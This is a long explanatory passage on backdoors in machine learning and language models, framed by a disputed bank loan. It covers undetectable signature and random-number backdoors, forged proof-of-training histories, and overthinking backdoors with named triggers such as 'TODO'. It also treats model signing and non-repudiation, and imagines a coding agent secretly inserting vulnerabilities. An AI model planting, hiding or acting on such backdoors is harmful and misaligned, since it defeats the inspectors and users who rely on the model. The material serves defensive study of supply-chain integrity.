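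Detecting a backdoor while it is active seems to be easier than finding it beforehand. The TrojAI testers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on a language model's internal values to recognise when a backdoor was active. The probes' median score was 0.993. Scores averaged 0.998 for backdoors trained to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those trained to produce it later. The testers needed examples containing the trigger to train these probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions other probes that scored above 0.99 without such examples, although only on models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose.

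Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. They leave models with more than seven billion weights to future research.

### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Better detectors might solve some of these problems, but not all. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor and showed how to build some. They consider a classifier with two possible answers, 1 and −1, such as approve and reject. Honest training takes data and returns a classifier *h*. A backdoor consists of two procedures:

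- Backdoor takes the same data and returns a classifier *h′* together with a secret key *bk*.
- Activate takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a slightly different input *x′* for which *h′* gives the opposite answer: *h′*(*x′*) = −*h′*(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h′* from an honestly trained classifier. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

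The definition has two versions, depending on what the tester can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if the tester still can't tell them apart when given a full description of the model, including its weights. A loan applicant has only black-box access to a bank's model, but the bank has the model file, so only a white-box undetectable backdoor would escape every efficient inspection the bank could make.

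### A backdoor that checks a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction works for any classifier. The attacker generates a key pair for digital signatures, builds the public key into the model and keeps the secret key. The model treats one part of each input as a message *m* and the rest, *z*, as a possible signature on it:

- *h′*(*m*, *z*) = −*h*(*m*, *z*) if *z* is a valid signature on *m*
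- *h′*(*m*, *z*) = *h*(*m*, *z*) otherwise

The attacker activates the backdoor by signing *m* and writing the signature over *z*. The change can be tiny if *z* consists of unimportant details, such as the last bits of the pixel values in a scanned payslip.

Testing can't reveal this backdoor, because any input on which the two classifiers disagree must contain a valid signature, and a tester without the secret key would have to forge one. Suppose signatures are 256 bits long and each message has only one valid signature. A tester who had made a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have made about 2^88 guesses, and the chance that any of them was right would be about 2^−168.

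The weights don't help the tester find such an input either, since the public key can only check signatures. But they may still reveal that the backdoor exists, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures. An inspector who recognised it would have good reason to suspect tampering, even without being able to activate the backdoor.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing activated inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key to activate new ones. This follows from the security of signatures, since activating a new input would require forging a signature. A clerk who had collected a thousand activated loan applications could resubmit one of them unchanged but could not activate the backdoor for a new applicant. Backdoors learned from poisoned data are much less exclusive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron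 Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors tested.

A signature backdoor is much easier to prove once someone has used it. If the bank still has the exact file of the disputed application and an inspector finds the signature check in the model, the inspector can run the check on that file. A valid signature would be almost impossible to explain as a coincidence. A rescanned or compressed copy of the application would probably have lost the signature.

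Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent (the usual training method) never changes it. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is similar in size. It stores its weights with enough redundancy that a small change to any single one doesn't affect the output. Since gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how such a change would affect the error, every adjustment is zero. However, a bank whose retraining changed nothing at all would have reason to be suspicious.

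### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which passes the input through many random cosine functions and trains only the weights *wᵢ* that combine them:

*h*(*x*) = sign of the sum of *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

In honest training, the numbers in each *gᵢ* come from a normal distribution. The attacker instead chooses a secret key *bk* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ* · *bk* is very close to a whole number plus one half. The attacker does the rest of the training honestly.

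Adding *bk* to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. For instance, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Their sum therefore changes sign too, and the decision flips.

Without the key, the *gᵢ* look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient method for distinguishing them from random numbers would also solve certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and have based much of the newest encryption on them.

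If the startup supplied the random numbers, the bank could therefore watch it run the correct program on the correct data and still receive a backdoored model. Any check on the training process would also have to cover the random numbers.

This construction has two weaknesses for the attacker. It is easy to replicate, because anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key. The key also gives its holder no advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better.

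### A backdoor that unlimited computing power would barely detect

Bogdanov and colleagues present a backdoor for deep networks that does give its holder more power than anyone else. It is also statistically undetectable, which means that even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess. The network has to meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the *n* numbers of the input by a random matrix *A* with only *m* rows, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The entries come from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
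- The later layers roughly preserve distances. Their distortion *β* is the most they stretch any distance divided by the least they stretch any distance.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

The attacker chooses a random pattern *z* of *n* plus and minus ones, then draws *A* at random on the condition that *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*, *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*, so the later layers receive nearly identical numbers for *x* and *x* + *z*. The payload is thus a collision, in which the model treats two different inputs as the same. This could let someone fool a system that matches images, but it would be less useful to an unqualified loan applicant, because adding *z* barely changes the model's output.

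The backdoor is hard to detect because an honest random matrix of this shape almost certainly has patterns like *z* too. Finding one is hard, but the attacker avoids the search by choosing the pattern first. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of patterns varies little from one matrix to another, so choosing first only slightly favors matrices with many of them. The main difference between the attacker and an honest trainer is therefore that the attacker knows a pattern, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that knowledge.

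Their theorem gives two quantities. The first is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest possible gap between a test's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. It is at most of order √(*m*/*n*). The second is the strength of the backdoor, which compares the closest collision that an efficient outsider can find with the collisions that the key provides. It is at least of order

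2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × *β*)

Suppose a network compresses *n* = 10,000 inputs to *m* = 100 numbers. The distance bound is about √0.01 = 0.1. The strength is about 2^100/(1,000*β*) ≈ 10^27/*β*, so the attacker's collisions are vastly closer than anyone else's unless the distortion is also enormous. Both figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors, which could noticeably raise the distance bound.

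A distance of 0.1 means that no test can have a detection rate more than ten percentage points above its false-alarm rate. If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, a tester can be right at most 55% of the time. For the Lazarus detector, the gap between the two rates was about 82 points. Cryptographers usually require a gap much smaller than ten points. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve a gap on the order of ten points, though such a test would be of little use to a bank.

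In the researchers' small experiments, a network that met the constraints learned to represent images of clothing well enough for a simple classifier to label about 89% of them correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In a separate test of a single layer with *n* = 100 and *m* = 10, the planted pattern gave an output of size 1.6 × 10^−10, while the smallest output that three search methods found was 0.03. This backdoor is much stronger than the theorem guarantees at that size. The researchers say they made *Az* so small that the statistical guarantee no longer applies, although they think detecting the difference may still be computationally infeasible.

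They also suggest using such a backdoor honestly, to prove who trained a model. The trainer publishes *z*, and anyone can run the model on *z* and on an input of all zeros to check that the outputs nearly match. Nobody else could have found such a pattern efficiently. But once *z* is public, anyone can present it, so a trainer who wants to prove authorship more than once needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it. The proof only identifies someone who knows how the first layer was generated, and that could be a supplier of random numbers who had no other role in the training.

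### How far the theorems reach

Neither white-box result applies to the bank's language model. Large language models learn their first layer instead of leaving it random, and they are far more complicated than one layer of cosines. Bogdanov and colleagues' second constraint would be hard to meet even in a simpler loan model, because reducing many numbers to one yes-or-no score doesn't preserve distances. They avoided classification in their own experiment for this reason. Without the constraint, the backdoor would still be hidden, but outsiders might be able to find collisions too.

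Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss earlier research that extends white-box undetectability to some language models. The method scrambles programs in a way that is far too slow for practical use, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

The theorems also depend on unproved assumptions. The signature construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It works with almost any signature scheme, so an attacker can switch schemes if some elliptic curves turn out to be weak. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. This result doesn't rule out one-way functions, because it is still unknown whether such problems have efficient algorithms.

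In November 2026, Anthropic published a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattices with a special structure. The white-box constructions assume that lattice problems are hard in general, so the algorithm doesn't refute their assumptions, but an extension to other lattices might. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of what the algorithm means for these backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues' distance bound would hold even if lattice problems became easy, because it doesn't depend on a cryptographic assumption. Their backdoor would then be as hard to detect as before, but its owner would lose the advantage over everyone else.

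The theorems show that a capable attacker could plant a backdoor that inspectors can't find, so a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. They don't show that a particular model has such a backdoor, or even that one is likely. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is good advice for a bank choosing a supplier, but it doesn't help a bank that wants to disown a loan, because the mere possibility of an undetectable backdoor could be used to excuse any model's decision.

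Most real attackers have also used methods that leave evidence. The malicious templates on Hugging Face were readable text, and a poisoned model often leaks its trigger. An inspection that finds nothing therefore makes the common kinds of backdoor less likely.

### Stopping a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to stop a backdoor from working without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which runs the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. They prove that this makes the model give similar answers to similar inputs, however maliciously someone designed it, so an attacker who can make only small changes to an input can't flip the decision.

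Adding noise to the input would defeat a simple signature backdoor. If the noise flips each bit of a 256-bit signature with a probability of 1%, the whole signature stays intact in only 0.99^256, or about 8%, of the noisy copies. The model gives its ordinary answer on the other 92%, so the average answer hardly changes.

The defence works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature can still be recovered after the noise damages it. In the worst case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would make the model useless. It is also unclear how to add harmless noise to a loan application, where changing one digit of an income can rightly change the decision. Averaging also does not prevent Bogdanov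 and colleagues' collisions, because their attacker wants different inputs to get the same answer.

Another option is to switch off neurons that do almost nothing on ordinary inputs, then train the model briefly to repair any damage. Lazarus hides its payload in these neurons, so this is an obvious defence to try against it, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test it. More generally, Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's methods for removing backdoors reduced the threat but never guaranteed that a model was free of backdoors.

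Unlike these repairs, adding noise to the inputs does not change the weights, so a bank in a dispute could start immediately without destroying evidence.

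## What tampering does to integrity and availability

The bank can check that its model file hasn't changed, check how the startup made the model, and test what the model does. These checks concern three different kinds of integrity:

- Artefact integrity: the file in use is bit for bit the file that the bank approved.
- Process integrity: the startup made the model from the declared data, code and random numbers, by the declared procedure.
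- Behavioural integrity: the system does what the bank authorised, on every input that may reach it.

The bank cares most about how the model behaves, but it can't test every possible application. The model's files and training process are easier to check, yet both can be exactly as declared while the model misbehaves.

### An honest process with a bad result

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a network to recognise vehicles from recordings made at road junctions. About 84% of the 9,600 recordings were of cars and 2.7% were of trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the network misclassified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three training runs.

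Suppose an annotator made these changes before anyone recorded a hash of the labels. The developer then trains on exactly the declared data with the declared program and releases the resulting file unchanged. The file and the process both pass inspection, but the network classifies nearly every truck as a car.

Dahme reports that overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Getting every example of a class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test set, which for trucks is under three percentage points. A network that had recognised most trucks should still have lost about two points, so the absence of any drop is harder to explain. The untampered network may already have mistaken many trucks for some other vehicle. A breakdown by vehicle type should still have exposed the problem. A review of the truck labels might also have exposed it, because the 48 recordings were about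 26% of the trucks in the training data.

Dahme also tried adding a small mark to the poisoned examples as a trigger, but the network misread 94.9% of trucks with or without it, so the result is a targeted error rather than a backdoor. A backdoor that needed its trigger would not show up in the breakdown by vehicle type either.

### What a signature on a model certifies

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program hashes every file in the package, which may include the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, then signs a list of the files and their hashes. A user verifies the signature and checks the download against the list.

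A signer can use an ordinary key or Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an account and records the signing in a public log. If the startup had signed its model this way, the borrower in the disputed loan would have an independent record to show whether the bank had edited its copy.

Adoption of model signing is still patchy. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, has worked with OpenSSF to sign models automatically at upload. In a July podcast from OpenSSF (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, said that model hubs and frameworks still needed to adopt signing more widely. A framework such as PyTorch, which many developers use to load models, could one day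 refuse any model whose signature fails verification. Until then, signatures mostly protect people who check them themselves or trust a hub to do it.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that a "signed" status on Kaggle confirms a model's authenticity. More precisely, it confirms which account uploaded the files and that nobody has changed them since. If the startup uploads a model with a backdoor, the signature also covers the backdoor. If the bank later found seven edited neurons and repaired them, the repaired model would fail the signature check.

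### Where a file came from

An attestation can add a signed statement about how the file was made. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes attestations for ordinary software that name the source repository, the exact version of the source code and the automated workflow that built the package. Attackers have published malicious software with valid attestations at least twice.

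In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow, so they carried valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those releases had none. According to PyPI (2024), the registry that hosts the library, the missing attestations helped make the later batch detectable. Attestations were useful to investigators, but they couldn't have warned anyone about the first batch.

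In May 2026 attackers did the same to TanStack, a family of web-development packages. Kurmi (2026), whose company detected the attack, reports that the attackers hijacked credentials in the project's release pipeline and that the malicious packages carried valid attestations. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* counts 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

In both cases the attestations correctly identified the pipeline, so the check passed even though an attacker was using the pipeline and process integrity had failed. A bank that relies on the startup's attestations therefore also relies on the security of the startup's training machines.

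OpenSSF wants to attach more statements to models, such as which dataset a model was trained on, how it scored on a test, or which larger model it was compressed from. The current format allows one statement per file, so a long pipeline could produce tens of files. The group has considered a single file with one statement per line, but Maruseac points out that someone could delete a line. For example, a dishonest startup might delete the line that records a failed test.

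### Proving how training ran

A proof of training would let the bank check the process without trusting the startup. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method for this, proof-of-learning. The developer saves regular checkpoints during training, along with the examples and random numbers used between them. An auditor then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints.

Suppose an interval begins with weights W₁ and ends with W₂, and the auditor's repetition of it ends with W′. W′ and W₂ rarely match exactly, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and so round the results differently. The auditor therefore accepts the interval if the distance between W′ and W₂ is at most some tolerance δ.

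This tolerance makes forgery possible. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how someone who has only a finished model can invent a training history for it. The forger makes up a chain of checkpoints that leads to the finished weights in steps shorter than δ, then alters some training examples until training on them hardly changes the weights. When the auditor repeats an interval, W′ stays close to W₁, which is close to W₂, so the interval passes. An engineer at the startup who had edited a few neurons could use this method to make the edited weights look like the result of ordinary training.

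Controlling how the hardware rounds numbers can make a repeated training run match the original exactly, so the audit doesn't need to allow for small numerical differences. But Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that such audits either expose the developer's data and weights or require as much computing power as the original training.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. The developer then proves that the declared training procedure turns the committed data into the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model, because it runs for a long time, carries information from step to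 step and often uses random numbers.

Liang and colleagues compare several systems, including Kaizen and ZKAudit, which prove individual training steps for small image-recognition networks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that trains only a small adapter for a language model and proves each step.

| System | What it proves | Size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
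| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million weights | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of adapter training | Smaller of two adapters | 16.8 s | 0.008 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 s | under 0.5 s |

At 16.8 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps of adapter training would take one machine about 47 hours. A startup could spend that long on an important model. At Kaizen's speed, proving the same number of steps would take 102 days, for a network hundreds of times smaller than a typical language model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the prover's overhead as the main obstacle and discusses specialised hardware as a way to reduce it. For now, the startup might be able to prove its own fine-tuning but not the pretraining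 of the public model it started from, so a backdoor in that model could survive.

Liang and colleagues' own system saves computation by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't adapt the model to the test. But the auditor could find a backdoor only if the test texts included its trigger.

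The timings are also sums of separately measured operations on synthetic numbers, including some estimates, so a complete proof may take longer. The system proves the score of a rounded copy of the weights, which an attacker could exploit with a backdoor that behaves differently before and after rounding.

### Who chooses the random numbers

Because of Goldwasser and colleagues' random-number backdoor, a proof of training also has to show where the random numbers came from. The bank and the startup could choose them together:

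1. The startup commits to its data, its training program and a secret random number *a*.
2. The bank replies with its own random number *b*.
3. The startup combines *a* and *b* into a seed, and a published generator expands the seed into all the random numbers for the training.

The startup fixed *a* before it saw *b*, and the bank chose *b* without knowing *a*, so neither could control the seed. If the startup could still change its data after learning the seed, it could try different versions until one gave the result it wanted. The startup could also abandon runs it didn't like and ask for a new *b*, so the bank should record every attempt. The seed must also determine the order of the training examples.

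### Which checks catch which changes

The table assumes that the model has a backdoor with a trigger and that nobody has forged a signature or a proof.

| Tampering | File signature | Attested or proved training | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data before release | Misses it | Misses it, unless the data changed after the commitment | Miss it without the trigger |
| Weight edit before signing | Misses it | Catches it, if the record covers the final weights | Miss it without the trigger |
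| Weight edit after signing | Catches it | Catches it, if the record covers the final weights | Miss it without the trigger |
| Template rewritten on the hosting site | Catches it, if the signature covers the template | Misses it | Miss it without the trigger and the downloaded template |
| Tampered random numbers in training | Misses it | Misses it, unless the proof covers their source | Miss it without the attacker's key |

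Data poisoning happens before the startup signs anything, so the signature still verifies. A proof of training confirms only that the startup used the data it committed to. Dahme suggests making this commitment by combining the hashes of all the examples and labels into one value. The training program can recompute this value and stop if anyone has changed a label since the commitment, but it can't detect labels that were wrong from the start.

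A bank that can trust its copy of the training data has an unusually good behavioural test for poisoning. Banerjee suggests running all of it through the finished model and looking for misbehaviour, since poisoned examples usually contain the trigger. This would take a lot of computing power, and it might miss an inductive backdoor, whose trigger may not appear in the data.

If someone edits the weights before the startup signs them, the signature still verifies. A proof of training would fail, because the declared procedure doesn't produce the edited weights. An attestation would expose the edit only if it recorded the hash of the weights at the end of training and someone compared that hash with the signed file's. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the edit, since edits like Lazarus barely affect behaviour without the trigger.

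If the edit comes after signing, the file no longer matches the signed list or the weights in the training record. But an attacker might sign the edited file with a different key, so the bank has to check who signed it as well as whether the signature is valid. Tests are no better at finding this edit than one made before signing, because the time of signing doesn't affect how the model behaves.

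Whether a signature reveals a rewritten template depends on which files it covers. Changing the template inside a GGUF file breaks a signature on that file. If the template is a separate file, the signature protects it only if the signed list includes it. According to sigstore's *Releases*, users can tell the checking program to ignore files that aren't on the list, which might let an attacker add a malicious template unnoticed. If the account that signed the model also rewrites the template, as Mir2k did with its own models on Hugging Face, a hub that signs uploads automatically would sign the new version too.

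Proof of training does not cover the template, which someone changed after training ended. A behavioural test can reveal the backdoor only if it uses the template that came with the download and includes the trigger. A tester who substitutes a clean template removes the backdoor from the test.

A model trained with tampered random numbers passes the signature check because the startup signs it after training. Its proof of training also passes if the startup could choose the numbers freely. Under Goldwasser and colleagues' assumptions, no practical test can find the backdoor without the key.

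### Payloads that deny service

An attacker can also use a backdoor against availability. The payload in the 250-document study was gibberish, and a loan agent that produced gibberish or refused to answer would leave the applicant without a decision. *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that removes the end-of-text marker from poisoned examples, so the triggered model keeps writing indefinitely. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an attack that makes a model use more computing resources by flipping individual bits of its weights.

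Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the operator pays for every token. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained six open models to reason at great length after the phrase "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations." Each poisoned example had a long, fluent passage before the correct reasoning that contributed nothing to the solution. The trigger made the models' reasoning 7 to 18 times longer on a set of difficult mathematics problems and 30 to 64 times longer on primary-school ones.

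Liu and colleagues' claim that the final answers remain consistent is true of only some of the models. With the longer of two kinds of padding, the trigger did not change the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model on either set. The smallest model's accuracy on the primary-school problems fell by 82%. The researchers poisoned 10% to 40% of the fine-tuning data, so the most likely attacker is someone who supplies much of that data or does the fine-tuning.

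In a test of whether the padding was noticeable, a classifier trained on features of its style correctly distinguished triggered from ordinary reasoning 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator would do far better by counting tokens.

Yi and colleagues built a backdoor whose strength can be adjusted by repeating the trigger word, "TODO". Each repetition makes the model add another round of unnecessary checking. On difficult mathematics problems, a backdoored version of the 32-billion-weight model QwQ wrote an average of 269 tokens without the trigger, 759 with one "TODO" and 891 with two. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 78%, while a version fine-tuned without the backdoor stayed at about 50%. Fine-tuning on short solutions may have made both versions reason too briefly, so that the extra checks helped. A bank that looked only at accuracy would therefore mistake the trigger's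 effect for an improvement.

How much damage this does depends on how many requests contain the trigger. If a share *p* of them do, and each takes *k* times the normal amount of work, the total workload grows by a factor of

1 + *p*(*k* − 1)

With *k* = 50, triggering 2% of requests nearly doubles the workload. With *k* = 3.3, the value for two repetitions of "TODO", the same 2% adds less than 5%. The bank can protect its other customers by limiting how long the model reasons, but a triggered application might then reach the limit before the model makes a decision.

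### Sabotage and subversion

Sabotage is general damage to a model, which for Banerjee includes making it less computationally efficient, while subversion gives the model a specific malicious behaviour. A model sabotaged to overthink every request is easier to notice than one subverted to overthink only after a certain phrase.

In a real case of sabotage mentioned on OpenSSF's podcast, interns corrupted a checkpoint in other interns' training, which then restarted from that checkpoint and produced a less accurate model. Benchmarks can reveal such damage, but Banerjee warns that the cause may be hard to trace and that some attacks might reduce real-world performance without affecting benchmark scores.

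Repairs are also easier to verify after sabotage than after subversion. If someone sabotages the bank's model, the bank can restore an earlier checkpoint and measure whether performance has recovered. A subverted model probably performed normally all along, so good scores after a repair are weak evidence that it worked. The bank needs either the trigger or a trustworthy copy from before the tampering.

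### After a backdoor comes to light

Once the bank suspects a backdoor, it may have to give up availability to protect integrity. Withdrawing the model prevents further bad decisions but stops the lending service. The bank can keep using the model to serve honest applicants, but then every new approval is in doubt.

Suppose a shutdown costs the bank 50,000 dollars a day and an active backdoor would cost it 400,000. On average, withdrawing the model is cheaper if the chance that the backdoor is real exceeds 50,000/400,000, or 12.5%. The bank may also have less drastic options, such as having staff approve every loan or returning to an older model. The older model's signature can show that the file is unchanged, but not that it was free of backdoors when it was signed.

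False alarms can therefore be harmful. If a bank scanned ten clean models with the Lazarus detector, which wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean models in its test, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%, assuming that the errors are independent. A bank that shut down after every alarm would often interrupt its own service unnecessarily. Someone who wanted to disrupt the bank might be able to do so without a backdoor, by spreading a convincing rumour of one.

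The bank also has to deal with what the model has already produced. Banerjee imagines a coding agent that secretly adds vulnerabilities to American software for nine months. When its developer finds out, companies and the government have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. Banerjee doubts that a backdoor active in so many places would go unnoticed. But withdrawing an agent doesn't remove the code it has written, so even a much smaller case would require a search of that code.

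The time the search takes depends heavily on whether anyone knows the trigger. Suppose the bank's agent approved 200 loans a day for nine months, about 54,000 in total. At 20 minutes each, checking them all would take one reviewer 18,000 hours, or roughly ten years of work. If the bank knows that the trigger is a misspelt street name and has kept the original applications, a computer can find the relevant ones in minutes. Someone would still have to check those by hand, because an honest applicant might have made the same spelling mistake.

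A tampered model's decisions can also contaminate later models. If the startup used last year's approvals as training data, it has to find every model that learned from them. OpenSSF hopes to automate this with GUAC, a tool that would use signed records of each model's origins to list all the models trained on a given dataset. GUAC could find only the connections that someone recorded. The startup can retrain the listed models, but the bank can't withdraw a signed loan approval as easily, because the borrower has the letter and may already have spent the money.

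## Non-repudiation and the argument that tampering defeats it

The bank can't take back the letter that approved the disputed loan, so it can escape the loan only by denying that the approval was its own. Non-repudiation is supposed to make such denials fail. The bank might reply that a signature can't rule out denial if someone could have tampered with the model behind it. If the bank is right, signatures can't rule out denial for any document that an automated system signs.

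### What the standards define

*Nonrepudiation of Digital Signatures* (Just, 2011) suggests that the term "non-repudiation" grew out of a 1976 paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who wanted unforgeable signatures so that nobody could later repudiate a message. By the 1980s, supporters of the new technology were presenting non-repudiation as one of its four main benefits.

Official definitions still differ. NIST's *non-repudiation*, a glossary entry, lists eleven, two of them identical. Three of them would lead to different results for the loan:

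- Key: a third party can verify that data came from a specific entity that holds the private key.
- Action: the service protects against someone who falsely denies having performed a certain action.
- Responsibility: a party is unable to deny responsibility for a specific act.

The signature on the loan letter easily meets the definition based on the key. It meets the one based on action only if what the agent did counts as the bank's action. It can't establish responsibility on its own, because that also depends on contracts and law. Non-repudiation is also meant to protect only against false denials, and the bank's denial may be true if someone tampered with the model.

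The international standard *Information security — Non-repudiation* (ISO/IEC, 2020) describes a service that produces and preserves evidence about a claimed event, so that people can resolve disputes about whether it happened. The evidence can be a digital signature, or a code made with a shared secret key if a separate authority generates the code, since neither party could then have forged it. The standard also requires a clear security policy and a legal environment, and leaves arbitrating disputes to others.

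The standard names eight kinds of non-repudiation, including origin, sending and delivery. *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) quotes a related draft in which proof of origin combines proof of who sent a message with proof of who is responsible for approving its content. A person who writes and sends a letter is usually also the person responsible for approving its content. In the disputed loan, the agent sent the letter, and the parties disagree about whether anyone at the bank approved it.

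Expectations of non-repudiation have also become more modest. ITU (1996), the UN's telecommunications agency, promised "irrefutable evidence" of who sent and received data. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, writes that non-repudiation supplies evidence a third party can use if someone denies sending or receiving a message, but doesn't prevent the denial. Someone has to generate this evidence at the time of the act, which is a problem for a bank that first asks months later why its model approved a loan.

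### Technical and legal senses

Shirey distinguishes technical from legal non-repudiation. Technical non-repudiation is the assurance that a signature that verifies with a public key was made with the matching private key. Legal non-repudiation is how well someone can establish who possessed or controlled that private key.

The bank concedes that its own key signed the letter and that no thief ever had a copy. The dispute is about why the bank's own software used the key, so even Shirey's legal sense of non-repudiation is too narrow to cover it.

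Courts consider much more than the signing key. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, lists grounds on which people can contest a document they admit signing, such as having been under age, drunk, under duress or mistaken about a fact. Some digital certificates contained a "non-repudiation bit", a setting meant to show that the signer intended to be bound. The column points out that the signer can reply that they didn't know their machine would set it. It concludes that non-repudiation is a matter of degree, and that we know a document couldn't be repudiated only after a court has said so.

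McCullagh and Caelli add that the technical sense of non-repudiation can change who bears the burden of proof. When someone denies a paper signature, the common law normally requires the person relying on it to prove it genuine. Treating a verified digital signature as undeniable either shifts this burden to the alleged signer or removes the right to deny the signature at all.

Non-repudiation is easy to confuse with authentication and integrity. Suppose a bank sends a borrower a letter containing a loan decision made by a model. Authentication assures the borrower that the letter came from the bank, whereas non-repudiation also lets the borrower prove this to a judge. Integrity doesn't settle a dispute over the decision, since the letter can be intact even if someone tampered with the model that made the decision.

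Accountability is harder to separate from non-repudiation because the standards closely connect them. ISO/IEC states that evidence establishes accountability, and Shirey defines accountability as the ability to trace actions to an entity, which can then be held responsible. But if the bank had promised to honour every approval that carries its signature, it would have to answer even for a letter signed by a thief, and nobody would need to find out who had used the key.

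### What a machine did with a key

The idea that a signature is weak evidence of what a person meant is much older than AI agents. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) criticised the way companies sold public-key infrastructure, the system of certificates that links keys to names. They asked how the owner of a key could know who was using it. A virus might steal the key from an ordinary computer. A secure device could protect the key, but an infected computer might still get the device to sign something its owner never intended to. An attacker could also show the owner one document and send a different one for signature.

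Ellison and Schneier argue that vendors took a narrow term from cryptography and gave it a legal meaning. To cryptographers, non-repudiation meant that nobody could forge the signature without the key. Vendors lobbied for laws that made the owner of a certified key responsible for anything signed with it, even by a virus. Ellison and Schneier name Utah and Washington as states with such laws. They contrast this with card purchases by telephone, where a customer could dispute a charge and the merchant had to prove that the customer made the purchase.

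According to McCullagh and Caelli, a successful verification establishes that someone used the private key, but not that the alleged signer did so. For paper documents, an independent witness at the signing partly solves this problem. The authority that issues a digital certificate confirms who owns the key but plays no part when the key is used, so it is not such a witness.

McCullagh and Caelli's remedy is a trusted computing system. Independent evaluators would examine the signing mechanism, including its source code, to make sure it protects the key and does nothing except sign what the user wants. McCullagh and Caelli think it would then be fair to leave the burden of proof with the recipient, as for paper signatures.

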